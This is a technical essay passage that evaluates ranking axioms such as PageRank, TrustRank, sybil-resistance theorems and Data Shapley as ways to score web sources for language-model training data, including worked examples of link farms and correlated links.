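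Edge Multiplication would give the wrong result where each link takes a lot of work. A medical reference site might have ten thousand links that editors checked one by one, while another site with the same score has ten links that somebody added in an afternoon. The axiom implies that the number of links alone cannot give the first site more total influence. This is a milder form of the tennis problem. But a link graph doesn't record how much work went into a link, and a score that rewarded volume would mostly reward sites that generate links from templates. The score should therefore still satisfy Edge Multiplication, and a developer who knows that a site's links are carefully checked can give that site a higher baseline weight.

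### Copies

When pages with the same outgoing links merge, Node Redirect requires the merged page's score to be the sum of their scores, and collapsing requires the other pages to stay in the same order. This is right for counting votes, because an owner who splits a site into two copies, and splits its baseline weight too, gains no influence over other sites.

Problems arise when a developer uses the same score to select text. Suppose the developer keeps every source that scores at least 5. C passes with 7.95, but if it becomes two mirrored sites, they score 3.80 and 4.15 and both fail, although the text is the same. Suppose instead that the developer samples text in proportion to the scores, and that two independent sites, each with a score of 4, carry the same article. Their scores add up to 8 whether or not the sites merge, so the article enters the corpus twice as often as an article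 that only one such site carries. Two sets of links are better evidence that people value the article, but a model doesn't learn twice as much from seeing it twice as often.

A rival axiom, invariance to splitting of journals, addresses the first of these problems. Was and Skibski describe it as a property of Palacios-Huerta and Volij's journal ranking. If a journal splits into identical copies that share its citations equally, each copy keeps the original's full score, because the method divides a journal's score by its number of articles. A journal with a score of 10 and 100 articles gets 0.1, and so does each half with a score of 5 and 50 articles. With a score of this sort, having a mirror would not push C below a threshold.

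The two axioms apply to different quantities. Influence is a total, so it should add up across copies of a text, but quality should not, because two copies are no better than one. A developer needs Node Redirect to score influence and the journal axiom to score quality. Of the two, PageRank satisfies only Node Redirect.

Node Redirect and collapsing also both identify copies by their outgoing links alone, not by their text. Any two pages without outgoing links therefore count as copies, even if their text is unrelated, while two identical articles whose menus have different links do not. Deduplication has to compare the text itself, before any use of the links.

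Deleting self links, as suggested above, violates Node Redirect. Suppose each of two pages links to itself, to the other and to a third page. If we ignore self links, each page sends half of its vote to the other and half to the third page. If we then merge the two pages, the links between them become self links, so the whole vote goes to the third page and its score rises. PageRank is the only rule that satisfies all six axioms, so any repair to it must violate at least one of them.

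### Links from different hands

Edge Swap requires that if two sources have the same score and the same number of outgoing links, swapping a link from one with a link from the other leaves every score unchanged. A linking source can therefore affect other scores only through its own score and its number of links. This prevents arbitrary exceptions. Without the axiom, a developer would have to justify every distinction between linking sources.

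Edge Swap, though, ignores some distinctions that matter a lot on the web. Suppose a chemical society and a celebrity magazine have the same score and twenty links each. If the society links to a chemistry course and the magazine links to a perfume shop, swapping those two targets should change what we believe about both, but under Edge Swap it leaves every score unchanged. Edge Swap also ignores who wrote the links. One page's links may come from an editor who read the targets and another's from a language model that inserted plausible addresses, but if the two pages have the same score and number of links, their links count equally.

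Some measures do distinguish between linkers. In Bonacich centrality, which Was and Skibski use as a comparison, a link passes on part of the linking page's score plus an amount equal to that page's baseline weight. Two linkers with the same total score but different weights therefore have different effects, which violates Edge Swap. Bonacich centrality also violates Edge Multiplication because it doesn't divide a page's vote among its links, so as it stands, it is a poor candidate for the web.

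One could instead keep PageRank and multiply what a source passes on by a reliability factor $q(u)$ between 0 and 1:

$$S(v) = a \sum_{u \to v} q(u)\,\frac{S(u)}{\text{out}(u)} + b(v)$$

Suppose a developer learns that a language model chose A's links and sets $q(A) = 0.5$, leaving B and C at 1. The scores fall to 3.86 for A, 1.82 for B and 3.37 for C. A moves ahead of C because the discount reduces the score A passes to others, while A's own incoming link still counts in full. The developer therefore needs separate corrections for doubts about a source's links and doubts about its text. Edge Swap is acceptable in a weaker form that applies only to sources that match in everything relevant the developer knows about them.

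### Chains and loose ends

The vote-by-committee and proxy axioms require influence to pass through intermediate pages without loss. PageRank with a decay factor violates both, as a score for training data should. If a library recommends a site, which recommends another, and so on for ten links, the library's staff know nothing about the last site. With a decay factor of 0.85 and one link per page, about 20% of the original contribution survives ten steps. Whether 20% is the right amount is an empirical question.

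Node Deletion and Edge Deletion limit which parts of the graph can affect a page's score. Under Node Deletion, removing an isolated page doesn't change the other pages' scores. This is reasonable for a measure of authority, but it can fail for a measure of a text's value, since the isolated page may hold the only other copy of an article, and removing it makes the remaining copy more valuable.

Edge Deletion implies that a source's outgoing links do not affect its own score unless some path leads back. This is useful because a bad site can't raise its score just by linking to universities. But outgoing links are also evidence of a source's quality. A host whose links nearly all lead to gambling pages has probably sold them or lost control of its pages, and a score that satisfies Edge Deletion can't reflect this unless the gambling pages link back. It seems better to use a one-sided version,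 which lets outgoing links lower a source's score but never raise it.

### Two reasonable requirements that conflict

One can start from properties that a ranking ought to have instead of amending PageRank's axioms. *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems* (Altman and Tennenholtz, 2008) precisely defines the two requirements, and Altman's theorem shows that no rule can meet both on every graph.

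The first axiom is transitivity, which says that better supporters mean a better rank. If each page that links to page A can be paired with a different page that links to page B and ranks at least as high, then B must rank at least as high as A. B must rank strictly higher if one of the pages linking to it is left over or ranks strictly above its partner. In the weak version, the paired pages must also have the same number of outgoing links. This condition is necessary for PageRank because it divides each page's vote among its outgoing links. If Yahoo and Microsoft rank equally but Yahoo links to more pages, a link from Yahoo is worth less.

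The second property is ranked independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the order of two pages depend only on how the pages linking to them compare in rank. Suppose one page has links from a low-ranked page and a high-ranked page, and another has links from two middle-ranked pages. The rule must order the two the same way in every graph where this pattern occurs.

Two graphs with five pages each are enough to show the conflict:

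| Page | Links to, in the first graph | Links to, in the second graph |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q, S | Q, R, S |
| P′ | Q, S | Q, R, S |
| Q | P, P′ | P, P′, R |
| R | P, P′ | P, P′, S |
| S | – | – |

In each graph, every page with outgoing links has the same number of them, so weak transitivity applies. The same pages link to P and P′, so P and P′ tie.

In the first graph, no page links to R, so R ranks below P and Q. Q must also rank above P. Q and R link to P, while P and P′ link to Q. Suppose Q ranked no higher than P. We could then pair Q with P and R with P′, and because R ranks strictly below P′, transitivity would put P below Q, contradicting the assumption. Among the four pages with outgoing links, the order from lowest to highest is therefore R, then P and P′, then Q.

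In the second graph, R has links from both of Q's linkers and from Q itself, so R ranks above Q. R also ranks above P. If it didn't, we could pair P's linkers Q and R with R's linkers Q and P, leaving P′ over, and transitivity would put R above P, a contradiction. P in turn ranks above Q. If it didn't, we could pair Q's linkers P and P′ with P's linkers Q and R, and since P′ is strictly below R, Q would rank below P, again a contradiction. This time the order of those four pages from the bottom up is Q, then P and P′, then R.

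In both graphs, P has links from the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked of the four linking pages, while Q has links from the middle two. Ranked independence requires P and Q to be in the same order in both graphs, but transitivity puts Q ahead in the first and P ahead in the second.

PageRank resolves the conflict by using the sizes of the scores. With a decay factor of 0.85 and baseline weights of 1, it gives:

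| Page | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| Q | 3.46 | 2.47 |
| R | 1.00 | 3.17 |

P's two linkers average 2.23 in the first graph, below the 2.90 of the pages in the middle. In the second graph they average 2.82, above the middle score of 2.60. PageRank takes these gaps into account, so it satisfies weak transitivity but violates ranked independence. Counting links satisfies ranked independence because it ties P and Q in both graphs, but it violates weak transitivity because it ignores which pages the links come from.

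Altman and Tennenholtz prove that the conflict also arises on strongly connected graphs, even when every page has exactly one outgoing link. It disappears only when there are very few pages. They conclude that a transitive ranking must either calculate with numbers or use ordinal rules that operate on the whole graph.

For training data, ranked independence is the axiom to give up. It discards how far one source outranks another, which a developer needs to know when deciding how much text to take. There is no obvious value in the consistency it provides about whether links from one low-ranked and one high-ranked source count for more than links from two middle-ranked ones.

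Transitivity is also too strong. Because a leftover linker must produce a strictly higher rank, a page with a hundred good links has to rank above an otherwise equal page if it gains one more link from a junk site. Altman and Tennenholtz define a weaker property, strong quasi-transitivity. Under this property, an extra linker can't lower a page's rank, but the page has to rank strictly higher only when every linker of the weaker page ranks strictly below its partner, so a rule may ignore the junk link. Strong quasi-transitivity is a sensible requirement for a source-quality score if the condition on equal numbers of outgoing links is added back.

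The weaker property is compatible with ranked independence, but the rule used to show this, recursive in-degree, is of little use here. In its simplest form, it ranks pages by their number of incoming links and breaks ties by comparing the highest-ranked page linking to each, so a source with 1,001 links from junk sites would outrank one with 1,000 links from the best libraries.

### Size, density and added links

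Boldi and Vigna checked eleven measures against three axioms in *Axioms for Centrality* (2013), and only harmonic centrality satisfied all three. They don't claim that the axioms define importance, and they describe their choice as containing "a large measure of arbitrariness". Researchers still use the axioms to evaluate new measures. For example, *A Centrality Measure Using Magnitude Homology* (2026) tests its measure against versions of the axioms for undirected graphs.

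Harmonic centrality barely satisfies the size axiom, which requires pages in a growing group to eventually outscore pages in a group of fixed size. In a group of 10 pages that all link to each other, each page scores 9. A ring, where each page links only to the next, must have about 4,550 pages before its pages match that score. To match a group of 20, it must have about 100 million.

A source-quality score should not have to satisfy the size axiom, so PageRank's failure to satisfy it is not a defect for this purpose. A large community can be a good sign, because a page in it has survived more scrutiny. But the axiom applies to any group of pages, including one that a single owner created last week, and having more pages does not by itself mean that they received more scrutiny.

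The density axiom applies to a group of pages that all link to each other and a ring of the same size, with one page from each joined by links in both directions. The connecting page in the fully linked group must score higher than the one in the ring. With four pages on each side, PageRank gives these two pages 10.40 and 7.30, and harmonic centrality gives them 5.08 and 4.33. Both measures satisfy the axiom whenever each side has at least three pages.

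The density axiom treats mathematicians who cite one another's notes the same as shops that exchange links for advertising, because both groups are densely linked. Dense linking is easy to produce on purpose, so density should be at most a clue to quality, and a scoring rule that ignores it is no worse for doing so. PageRank and harmonic centrality both reward density.

Score monotonicity requires that a new incoming link increase a page's score. Some old measures, such as closeness centrality, violate this axiom. A page's closeness is one divided by the sum of the distances to it from all pages that can reach it. If a page has one incoming link and gains a second, its closeness can fall from 1 to 1/2. Harmonic centrality always satisfies the axiom because any new link shortens at least one distance.

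A training-data filter should satisfy only part of the axiom. A new link should never lower its target's score, because otherwise people could damage a rival by linking to it from spam sites, but not every link needs to raise the score. A good compromise is to require what Boldi and Vigna prove for PageRank, that a new link raises the target's score if the linking page has a positive score and has no effect if the linking page scores zero. If only trusted sources have a positive baseline weight, a page that no trusted source can reach through links scores zero, so its links have no effect. PageRank with these weights satisfies the amended axiom without further changes.

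A filter that keeps the top tenth of sources depends on ranks, so it also matters whether a new link improves its target's rank. The link might raise other pages' scores by more than its target's. Was and Skibski report a proof that a new link can't lower its target's rank under PageRank. *Properties and Expressivity of Linear Geometric Centralities* gives a sufficient condition for scores based on distance: contributions fall as distance grows, and by less at each step. Harmonic centrality meets this condition, with contributions of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

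Neither result covers a developer who divides a fixed number of tokens in proportion to scores, because a page's score can rise without increasing its share of the total. Boldi and Vigna give an example with two pages, where the second links to the first and has all the baseline weight. The second page's score is 1, which is 54% of the total. If the first page links back, the second page's score rises to 3.60, but the first page's score rises by the same proportion, so the second page's share is still 54%.

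Satisfying all three axioms is easy. Boldi and Vigna multiply a page's number of incoming links by the number of pages that can reach it, and this crude score also satisfies them.

### What links leave out

A score could satisfy all of these axioms and still fail at its main task, because none of them concerns text. We need at least one requirement that does. If two sources have the same position in the graph, the one with better text should score higher. "Better" has to mean better for training, which in practice we have to judge with a quality classifier or experiments.

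Boldi and Vigna's own check of their axioms shows how much a link score can miss by ignoring text. They used a collection of about 25 million web documents and 149 search queries for which people had judged which documents were relevant. For each query, they took the pages that contained all the search terms, ranked them by links alone, and graded the first ten results on a scale where 1 is perfect:

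| Ranking method | All links | Without links inside a host |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (BM25, a standard formula based on word counts) | 0.584 | 0.584 |
| Harmonic centrality | 0.144 | 0.129 |
| PageRank, three decay factors | 0.106–0.109 | 0.131–0.135 |
| No ranking | 0.059 | 0.059 |

The differences between link measures are too small to trust, as Boldi and Vigna warn, but the gap between text and link measures is large enough. That gap is in relevance to a query, however, and a page can be irrelevant to a query and still be good training text. Removing links within hosts helped PageRank but hurt harmonic centrality, so the test doesn't clearly show whether such links are useful evidence.

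Another missing requirement is that redundant text should be worth less. Write $V(S)$ for the performance of a model trained on a set of sources $S$. Redundancy usually means that a source $x$ adds less to a large collection than to a smaller one inside it:

$$V(S \cup \{x\}) - V(S) \ge V(T \cup \{x\}) - V(T) \quad \text{when } S \subseteq T \text{ and } x \notin T$$

The hundredth recipe site in a corpus adds less than the first. Other sources become more useful when combined, and an advanced textbook may be useless until the model has also been trained on the basics. A fixed score per source can't express its worth, because that depends on what else is in the corpus. A requirement to account for this has to apply to the procedure that selects sources, which could, for instance, lower a source's score when the corpus already contains similar text.

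Sources also change. A hobbyist's site about fungi may earn links for ten years, then the domain expires and a stranger fills it with advertisements, but the old links remain until somebody removes them. If a corpus combines snapshots from many years, as CuraWeb does, a single score for such a domain will be wrong for some of them. It would be better to score each source at each date and count a link only toward text that was there when somebody made the link. The axioms compare graphs with one another but do not account for time.

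Finally, the axioms barely address an owner who creates many sources. Edge Multiplication and Node Redirect block two manipulations, but Was and Skibski note that PageRank remains open to others. Resistance to manufactured sources has to be a separate requirement, with its own theorems.

### Axioms for the value of data

A different set of axioms starts from the trained model. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. The contributors here are pieces of training data, which can be single examples or whole sources. Imagine adding the sources one at a time in random order and retraining the model after each. The value of a source is the average improvement when it arrives:

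$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the full set of $n$ sources, and the fraction is the chance that exactly the sources in $S$ come before source $i$. The Shapley value is the only rule with these four properties:

- A source that never changes the model's performance has a value of zero.
- Two sources that always have the same effect have the same value.
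- If performance is the sum of two test results, a source's value is the sum of its values for each test.
- The values add up to the performance gained from the full data set.

The first property ties the score to training, which no link axiom can do. A site whose text has no effect on the model's performance gets zero, however many links it has. The second resembles isomorphism, but it compares sources by their effects rather than their positions in a graph. The third suits an average over tasks, such as the CORE score. It would not suit a developer who cares about the model's worst result, because the minimum across tasks is not a sum of task results.

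The fourth property makes sense for dividing a payment, but it makes the values a poor guide to choosing data. Suppose source X raises performance by 10 points, X′ is an exact copy of X, and an unrelated source Y adds 6. X is worth 10 if it is added before its copy and nothing if it is added after, so X and X′ get 5 each and Y gets 6. A developer who had room for one source and chose by these values would pick Y and gain 6 points instead of 10. A developer who kept only sources with values above 5.5 would discard both copies of the best source.

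Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that selecting data by Shapley value can be no better than selecting at random unless the performance function has a suitable form.

An owner can also raise their total score by copying a page. If X and X′ belong to different owners, each gets 5. If the owner of X adds another copy, each of the three copies gets 3.33 and that owner's total rises to 6.67. Under Node Redirect, splitting a page in two leaves its total score unchanged if its baseline weight is split too. So a rule based on effects does not automatically resist duplication better than one based on links.

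A further objection is the amount of computation required. The exact formula requires the performance of a model trained on every possible subset of sources. Thirty sources have more than a billion subsets, and Common Crawl's graph has 118 million domains. Approximations sample a limited number of orderings of the sources, but each approximation still requires many training runs or a substitute for them. The values also depend on the model, the training recipe and the tests, so they may not carry over to the next model.

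The first two properties are still useful for checking a score that takes less compute to calculate. A developer can remove a group of highly scored sources, retrain a small model and see whether performance falls. If it doesn't, the score is measuring something other than training value.

### The requirements together

The amended forms in this table are inferences from the arguments above, not proposals from the papers that define the axioms.

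| Requirement | Verdict | Form that suits training data |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphism | Change | Sources tie only if their positions and outside assessments both match |
| Baseline | Keep | The weight carries outside knowledge, and a separate text filter can veto |
| Self edge | Reject | A source's links to itself have no effect |
| Edge Multiplication | Keep | As stated |
| Node Redirect and collapsing | Change | Influence adds up across copies, but the quality of their text does not |
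| Edge Swap | Change | Links are interchangeable only between sources that match in all known relevant respects |
| Vote by committee and proxy | Reject | Influence weakens with every step |
| Node Deletion | Keep for links | The value of a text may depend on isolated sources too |
| Edge Deletion | Change | Outgoing links may lower a source's score but not raise it |
| Weak transitivity | Change | Better linkers mean a better rank, but an extra link need not help |
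| Ranked independence | Reject | The sizes of the linkers' scores matter, not only their order |
| Size | Reject | Belonging to a larger group earns nothing by itself |
| Density | Reject | Dense linking earns nothing by itself |
| Score monotonicity | Change | No link lowers a score, and links from sources with some trust raise it |
| Response to text | Add | Of two sources in the same position, the one with better text scores higher |
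| Falling value of redundant text | Add | Applies to the selection of sources, not to fixed scores |
| Change over time | Add | Each source has a score for each date |
| Resistance to manufactured sources | Add | An owner gains nothing by creating more sources |
| Data Shapley: no effect, no value | Use as a check | Removing highly scored sources should make the model worse |
| Data Shapley: equal effects, equal value | Use as a check | Sources with the same effect on the model should score alike |
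| Data Shapley: values add up across tests | Keep for averages | Unsuitable if the aim is to raise the worst result |
| Data Shapley: values add up to the total | Reject | Suits the division of payments, not the selection of data |

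## Theorems on manufactured pages and dependent links

Node Redirect protects PageRank against page-splitting only if the copies divide one baseline weight among them, and nobody enforces this on the web. When all pages have the same baseline weight, each new page adds a full weight and passes most of it on through its links.

New pages are also cheap. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* lists the main costs as a domain name and an internet address for the server. An owner can spread both costs over a huge number of pages and host names, and free blog services remove the hosting bill too. The remaining cost used to be the readable text a page needs to get past a text filter, but a language model can now write that for almost nothing.

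### Link farms

A sybil is an extra identity, here a page or site, that one owner creates to look like an independent source. A link farm is a group of such pages built to raise a target page's link score.

Take a decay factor $a$ of 0.85 and a baseline weight of 1 for every page. A target with no incoming links scores 1. If its owner creates 100 pages that link only to it, each passes on 0.85 and the target scores $1 + 100 \times 0.85 = 86$. The owner can do better by linking the target back to all 100 pages, so that most of its score returns. Write $T$ for the target's score and $x$ for the score of each new page:

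$$x = 1 + \frac{aT}{100}, \qquad T = 1 + 100\,a\,x$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$T = \frac{1 + 100a}{1 - a^2} = \frac{86}{0.2775} \approx 310$$

| New pages | Target's score without links back | Target's score with links back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 86 | 310 |
| 10,000 | 8,501 | 30,634 |

Two worthless pages that exchange links with a third are enough to lift its score above that of C, the top page in the three-page example, which has a score of 7.95. Each new page added this way raises the target's score by about 3.06, so the score has no upper limit.

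A host graph blocks the simplest version of this, because all pages on one host form a single node. The owner then needs many hosts, but can create them as subdomains. A domain graph makes the farm more expensive, because each node requires a registered name.

Harmonic centrality, Common Crawl's preferred measure, has a different weakness. If a prominent host $u$ links to an obscure host $v$, then $v$ gets more than half of $u$'s score from that one link, regardless of how many other links $u$ has. This is because any host that reaches $u$ in $d$ clicks reaches $v$ in at most $d + 1$, and $1/(d+1)$ is at least half of $1/d$. By contrast, a new host that links to the target adds only 1 to its score. A host that 45 million others can reach in exactly three clicks scores 15 million, so a farm of 100 hosts makes no visible difference at that scale. An owner who wants a high harmonic centrality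 would do better to spend money on one good link than on new hosts.

### Baseline weight only on a seed set

Suppose that only a seed set, a group of trusted sources chosen by hand, has positive baseline weight. New pages then have a baseline weight of zero, so a farm can only recirculate score that comes in from outside.

Let the target receive an amount $e$ through links from pages that its owner does not control. It links to the farm, and the farm links back. If no page links to itself, score that leaves the target needs at least two steps to return, so at most a fraction $a^2$ of it comes back:

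$$T \le e + a^2 T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \le \frac{e}{1 - a^2} \approx 3.6\,e$$

One new page is enough to reach this limit, and adding more pages cannot raise the score above it. With self-links, the target could reach $e/(1 - a) \approx 6.67e$ on its own, which is another reason to delete them. The combined score of the target and its farm is also at most $6.67e$. That total matters to a developer who samples text in proportion to scores, because the owner may not care which of the pages enters the corpus.

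Was and Skibski's six axioms take the weights as given, and uniform weights and seed weights both satisfy all of them. Whether anyone can inflate a score without limit, or a farm can multiply it by at most 3.6, therefore depends entirely on which pages receive baseline weight. With seed weights, an owner can raise the score further only by increasing $e$, which requires links from pages that the seeds' score reaches.

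### TrustRank and its costs

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) uses a seed set to separate honest sites from spam. The method relies on what the paper calls approximate isolation, the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, because the people who make good pages have little reason to.

Their data came from the search engine AltaVista, whose index in August 2003 held several billion pages on 31 million sites. To find seeds from which trust would spread widely, they computed PageRank with every link reversed, which favours sites that lead to many others. They took the top 25,000 sites, dropped those that no major web directory listed, inspected 1,250 of the remaining 7,900 by hand, and kept 178 as seeds. Each seed had to be free of spam and run by an identifiable organisation, such as a university or a company, so that it was likely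 to stay good. TrustRank is PageRank with the baseline weight divided equally among these seeds.

For the test, Gyöngyi and his co-authors sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score, and sampled 50 sites from each. Of the 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, and the share reached 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. When the team formed groups of the same sizes from TrustRank scores, the top five groups contained almost no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average under TrustRank.

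This is good evidence that seeds help against spam, although one of the researchers made all the judgements. It is weaker evidence that they help filter training data, since a site can be free of spam and still have little worth learning.

One drawback of TrustRank is that it gives good sources a score of zero if no path of links leads to them from a seed. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, and all of them scored zero unless they were seeds. This did not worry Gyöngyi and colleagues, because such sites appear low in search results anyway, but it should matter more to a corpus builder, because an obscure site may hold text that exists nowhere else.

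Among sources that a seed can reach, the score also falls quickly with distance. If every page on a route has ten links, each step passes on 8.5% of the score, and a page three steps from a seed gets about 0.06% of the seed's score by that route. The choice of seeds also depends on which languages the reviewers can read. The team could not classify 43 sites in the test sample, mainly East Asian ones, because they had no English translation. If reviewers have the same difficulty when they choose seeds, good sites in those languages may be far from any seed.

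The other drawback is that trust leaks to bad pages. In a seven-page example from the paper, a single link from a good page to a bad one gives the bad page a score of 0.13. A good page that is not a seed gets 0.12, and another good page, with no incoming links, gets zero. Spammers can obtain such links by posting on an unmoderated message board. They can also build what the paper calls a honey pot, a useful resource, such as a copy of some software manuals, that contains hidden links to spam. When people link to the manuals, trust passes through them to the spam.

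### Why equal treatment fails

Could a cleverer formula resist sybils without a seed set? Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that it could not, if it treats all nodes alike. Their result uses these definitions:

- A rule is *symmetric* if it satisfies the isomorphism axiom.
- In a *sybil strategy*, an owner replaces one node with a group of nodes. The owner chooses the links within the group, but the group as a whole receives the same amount of trust from outside as the original node did.
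- A rule is *value-sybilproof* if no node in the group can score higher than the original node did.
- A rule is *rank-sybilproof* if no node in the group can catch up with an outside node that was ahead of the original.

The theorem is that no symmetric rule is rank-sybilproof, apart from trivial rules under which all nodes always tie.

The proof works by copying the whole graph. In the three-page example, B ranks last and C first. B's owner leaves the original pages unchanged and creates A′, B′ and C′, with the same links among them as among A, B and C. The new graph has two identical halves, so a symmetric rule must give C′ the same score as C. B's owner now has a page that ties for first. The argument works for any symmetric rule that ranks one node above another on some graph. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem in which the owner may add only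 one page.

The theorem does not cover seed weights, because they break the symmetry between the originals and the copies. If only the original A, B and C have positive weights, the three copies score zero. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton et al., 2018) draws the same conclusion for the web, that without trusted nodes a ranker cannot tell which of two copies is real. The amended isomorphism axiom, which lets outside assessments separate sources in matching positions, is therefore needed to resist sybils as well as to tell a textbook from fake reviews.

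A fixed viewpoint is necessary for sybilproofness but not always sufficient. One rule scores each node by its maximum flow from a trusted node, meaning the most trust that the trusted node can send it at once when each link has a limited capacity. Sybils cannot increase their owner's score, because all the trust they receive must enter the group through the same links from outside. Loiseau reports that the rule is value-sybilproof but not rank-sybilproof, since an owner can still rise in rank by lowering other nodes' scores.

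Suppose the trusted node can send 2 units to V and 1 unit to W, and V can send another 2 units to W. V scores 2 and W scores 3. V's owner then moves the link to W onto a new page that receives no trust. W's score falls to 1, while V keeps its score of 2 and now ranks above W.

Ranking nodes by their shortest path from the trusted node also avoids this problem. The shortest path to V never passes through pages that are themselves reached through V, so V's sybils cannot shorten it. V is also not on the shortest path to any page that is as close as V or closer, so V's owner cannot increase the distance to those pages. PathRank, which Loiseau describes as both value- and rank-sybilproof, works this way.

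In 2006, Cheng and Friedman analysed how much the best sybil attack can raise a page's PageRank score. Seed weights limit the gain, as the farm calculation showed, but do not make PageRank sybilproof. If one page receives 1 unit from outside and another receives 2, adding a single page can raise the first page's score to 3.6, above the second's.

### Rankings from one node's viewpoint

Altman and Tennenholtz (2010), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Personalized Ranking Systems*, asked which rules remain if sybil resistance is itself an axiom. In a personalised ranking system, every ranking starts from a chosen source node. The source might be a user of a social network, or for training data, a node that links to every seed. They impose four axioms. Two are familiar from rankings without a source: strong quasi-transitivity, and ranked independence, which here covers only pages that the source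 can reach. The other two are new:

- *Self-confidence.* The source ranks strictly first.
- *Strong incentive compatibility.* No page can improve its rank by changing its outgoing links or creating sybils.

Ranking nodes by distance from the source satisfies all four, but it produces too many ties. In a typical network, a huge number of nodes are two or three steps from any source.

The main theorem identifies every rule that satisfies the axioms. These rules all rank pages by distance first. Among pages at the same distance, they compare the best page that links to each. If those tie, a rule may compare how many equally good pages link to each. The rules differ only in how finely they count in this last step.

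A source-quality score does not need ranked independence, for the reasons given in the previous section, so a developer can use a finer rule. Altman and Tennenholtz show that breaking ties by the number of shortest paths from the source satisfies the other three axioms. If P and Q are both two clicks from the source, P through five different pages and Q through one, then P ranks higher, and neither owner can change that by adding pages.

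Personalised PageRank, which gives all baseline weight to the source, fails strong incentive compatibility for every decay factor. It also fails self-confidence unless the decay factor is below 0.5, so at the usual 0.85 a page can outrank the source even though all of the page's score comes from that source. Such outranking is not a serious problem for a corpus, because a seed need not be the best text available.

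A more serious disadvantage of the distance rule is that incentive compatibility protects against owners who create pages or rearrange their own links, but not against a bad link from somebody else. If a seed links to a junk site, that site is one step from the seed, like every other page the seed links to, even if there are 1,000 of them. Under personalised PageRank, the same link carries only a thousandth of what the seed passes on. A developer may reasonably accept some gain from sybils in return for less damage from careless links. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse) similarly limits the benefit of sybil attacks instead of trying to prevent it.

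Even a sybilproof ranking needs a suitable cut-off. Altman and Tennenholtz prove that their axiom protects a filter that keeps the first $k$ sources, for any fixed $k$. It doesn't protect a filter that keeps the top tenth, because $k$ then grows with the number of sources. Suppose there are 1,000 sources, the filter keeps 100, and a site ranks 150th. Its owner creates 500 empty sites that all rank last. The filter now keeps 150 of 1,500 sources, including the owner's original site, which still ranks 150th. Developers can avoid this by fixing the number of sources or tokens to keep in advance, or by counting only sources that the seeds can reach.

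### The price of resistance

Real spammers can also buy or hack existing sites. Farach-Colton and colleagues model this as a game in which a spammer can create pages for free, change the links on any page they own, and acquire existing pages at a price. Trusted pages are not for sale. The ranker can raise the price of a page by watching it more closely, but the prices of all untrusted pages must add up to 1.

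A rule is $\sigma$-spam resistant if the ranker can set prices so that a spammer must pay at least a fraction $\sigma x$ of the price of the whole untrusted web to capture a share $x$ of the total score. With $\sigma = 0.5$, for example, capturing 10% of the score costs at least 5% of that price. Any rule that doesn't use trusted pages has zero resistance.

A ranking rule can easily achieve unlimited resistance by scoring only trusted pages, which for a corpus would mean training only on the seeds. Farach-Colton and colleagues therefore also measure distortion, roughly how far a ranking departs from the one a surfer who only follows links would produce. They find that every ranking rule studied in the earlier literature has low resistance, high distortion or both.

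Their own analysis favours Min-PPR, a variant that they say Google used. It computes personalised PageRank from several trusted pages and gives each page the lowest of the results, rescaled so that the scores add up to 1. A site that gets a link from one trusted page by deception gains little unless the others lead to it as well. They prove that Min-PPR combines high resistance with low distortion if a random surfer's location soon stops depending on where she started. If that condition fails, no variant of PageRank has low distortion. The method also shows which pages would be most valuable to a spammer, so a developer with a few reviewers could decide which sites to check first.

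### Links whose authors do not judge separately

Sybil theorems concern owners who control several pages, but links can also mislead when every page has a different, honest owner. A thousand links are strong evidence about a site only if the people who made them judged it independently.

Treat each link as a measurement of the target's merit with some error. Suppose the errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ (a different sigma from the one for spam resistance), and any two have correlation $r$. The correlation is between errors, so authors who agree because the site really is good do not count as dependent. The average of $n$ such measurements has an error variance of

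$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr]$$

With $m$ independent measurements, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent links:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

| Links | $r = 0.01$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

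If the errors in links have a correlation $r$ of 0.1, a thousand links count as about ten independent ones, and a million count as hardly more. The effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, because averaging removes the errors that authors make separately but not the errors they share.

Pages written by one language model are likely to share errors. A thousand owners of small websites might each ask the same model for a page of useful gardening links, without knowing one another or meaning to deceive anyone. If the model's training corpus contained too much text from a mediocre gardening shop, the shop may turn up on hundreds of their pages. Different models can share the error too if their training data overlap. There could even be a loop, in which link scores determine a model's training data, the model recommends the sites most discussed in that data, and those links raise the same sites'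 scores. The size of $r$ in practice has to be measured.

Edge Swap prevents PageRank from taking any of this into account. Suppose X has links from ten sites whose authors judged it independently, and Y has links from ten sites that used the same model and whose judgments have a correlation of 0.5. All 20 linking sites have the same score and the same number of outgoing links. X has as much evidence as ten independent links provide, and Y has as much as about 1.8 would. If five of X's linkers swap targets with five of Y's, X and Y each have the equivalent of about 6.7 independent links, because the five independent links count as 5 and the five dependent ones as about 1.7. Our view of both sites should change, but Edge Swap requires every score to stay the same.

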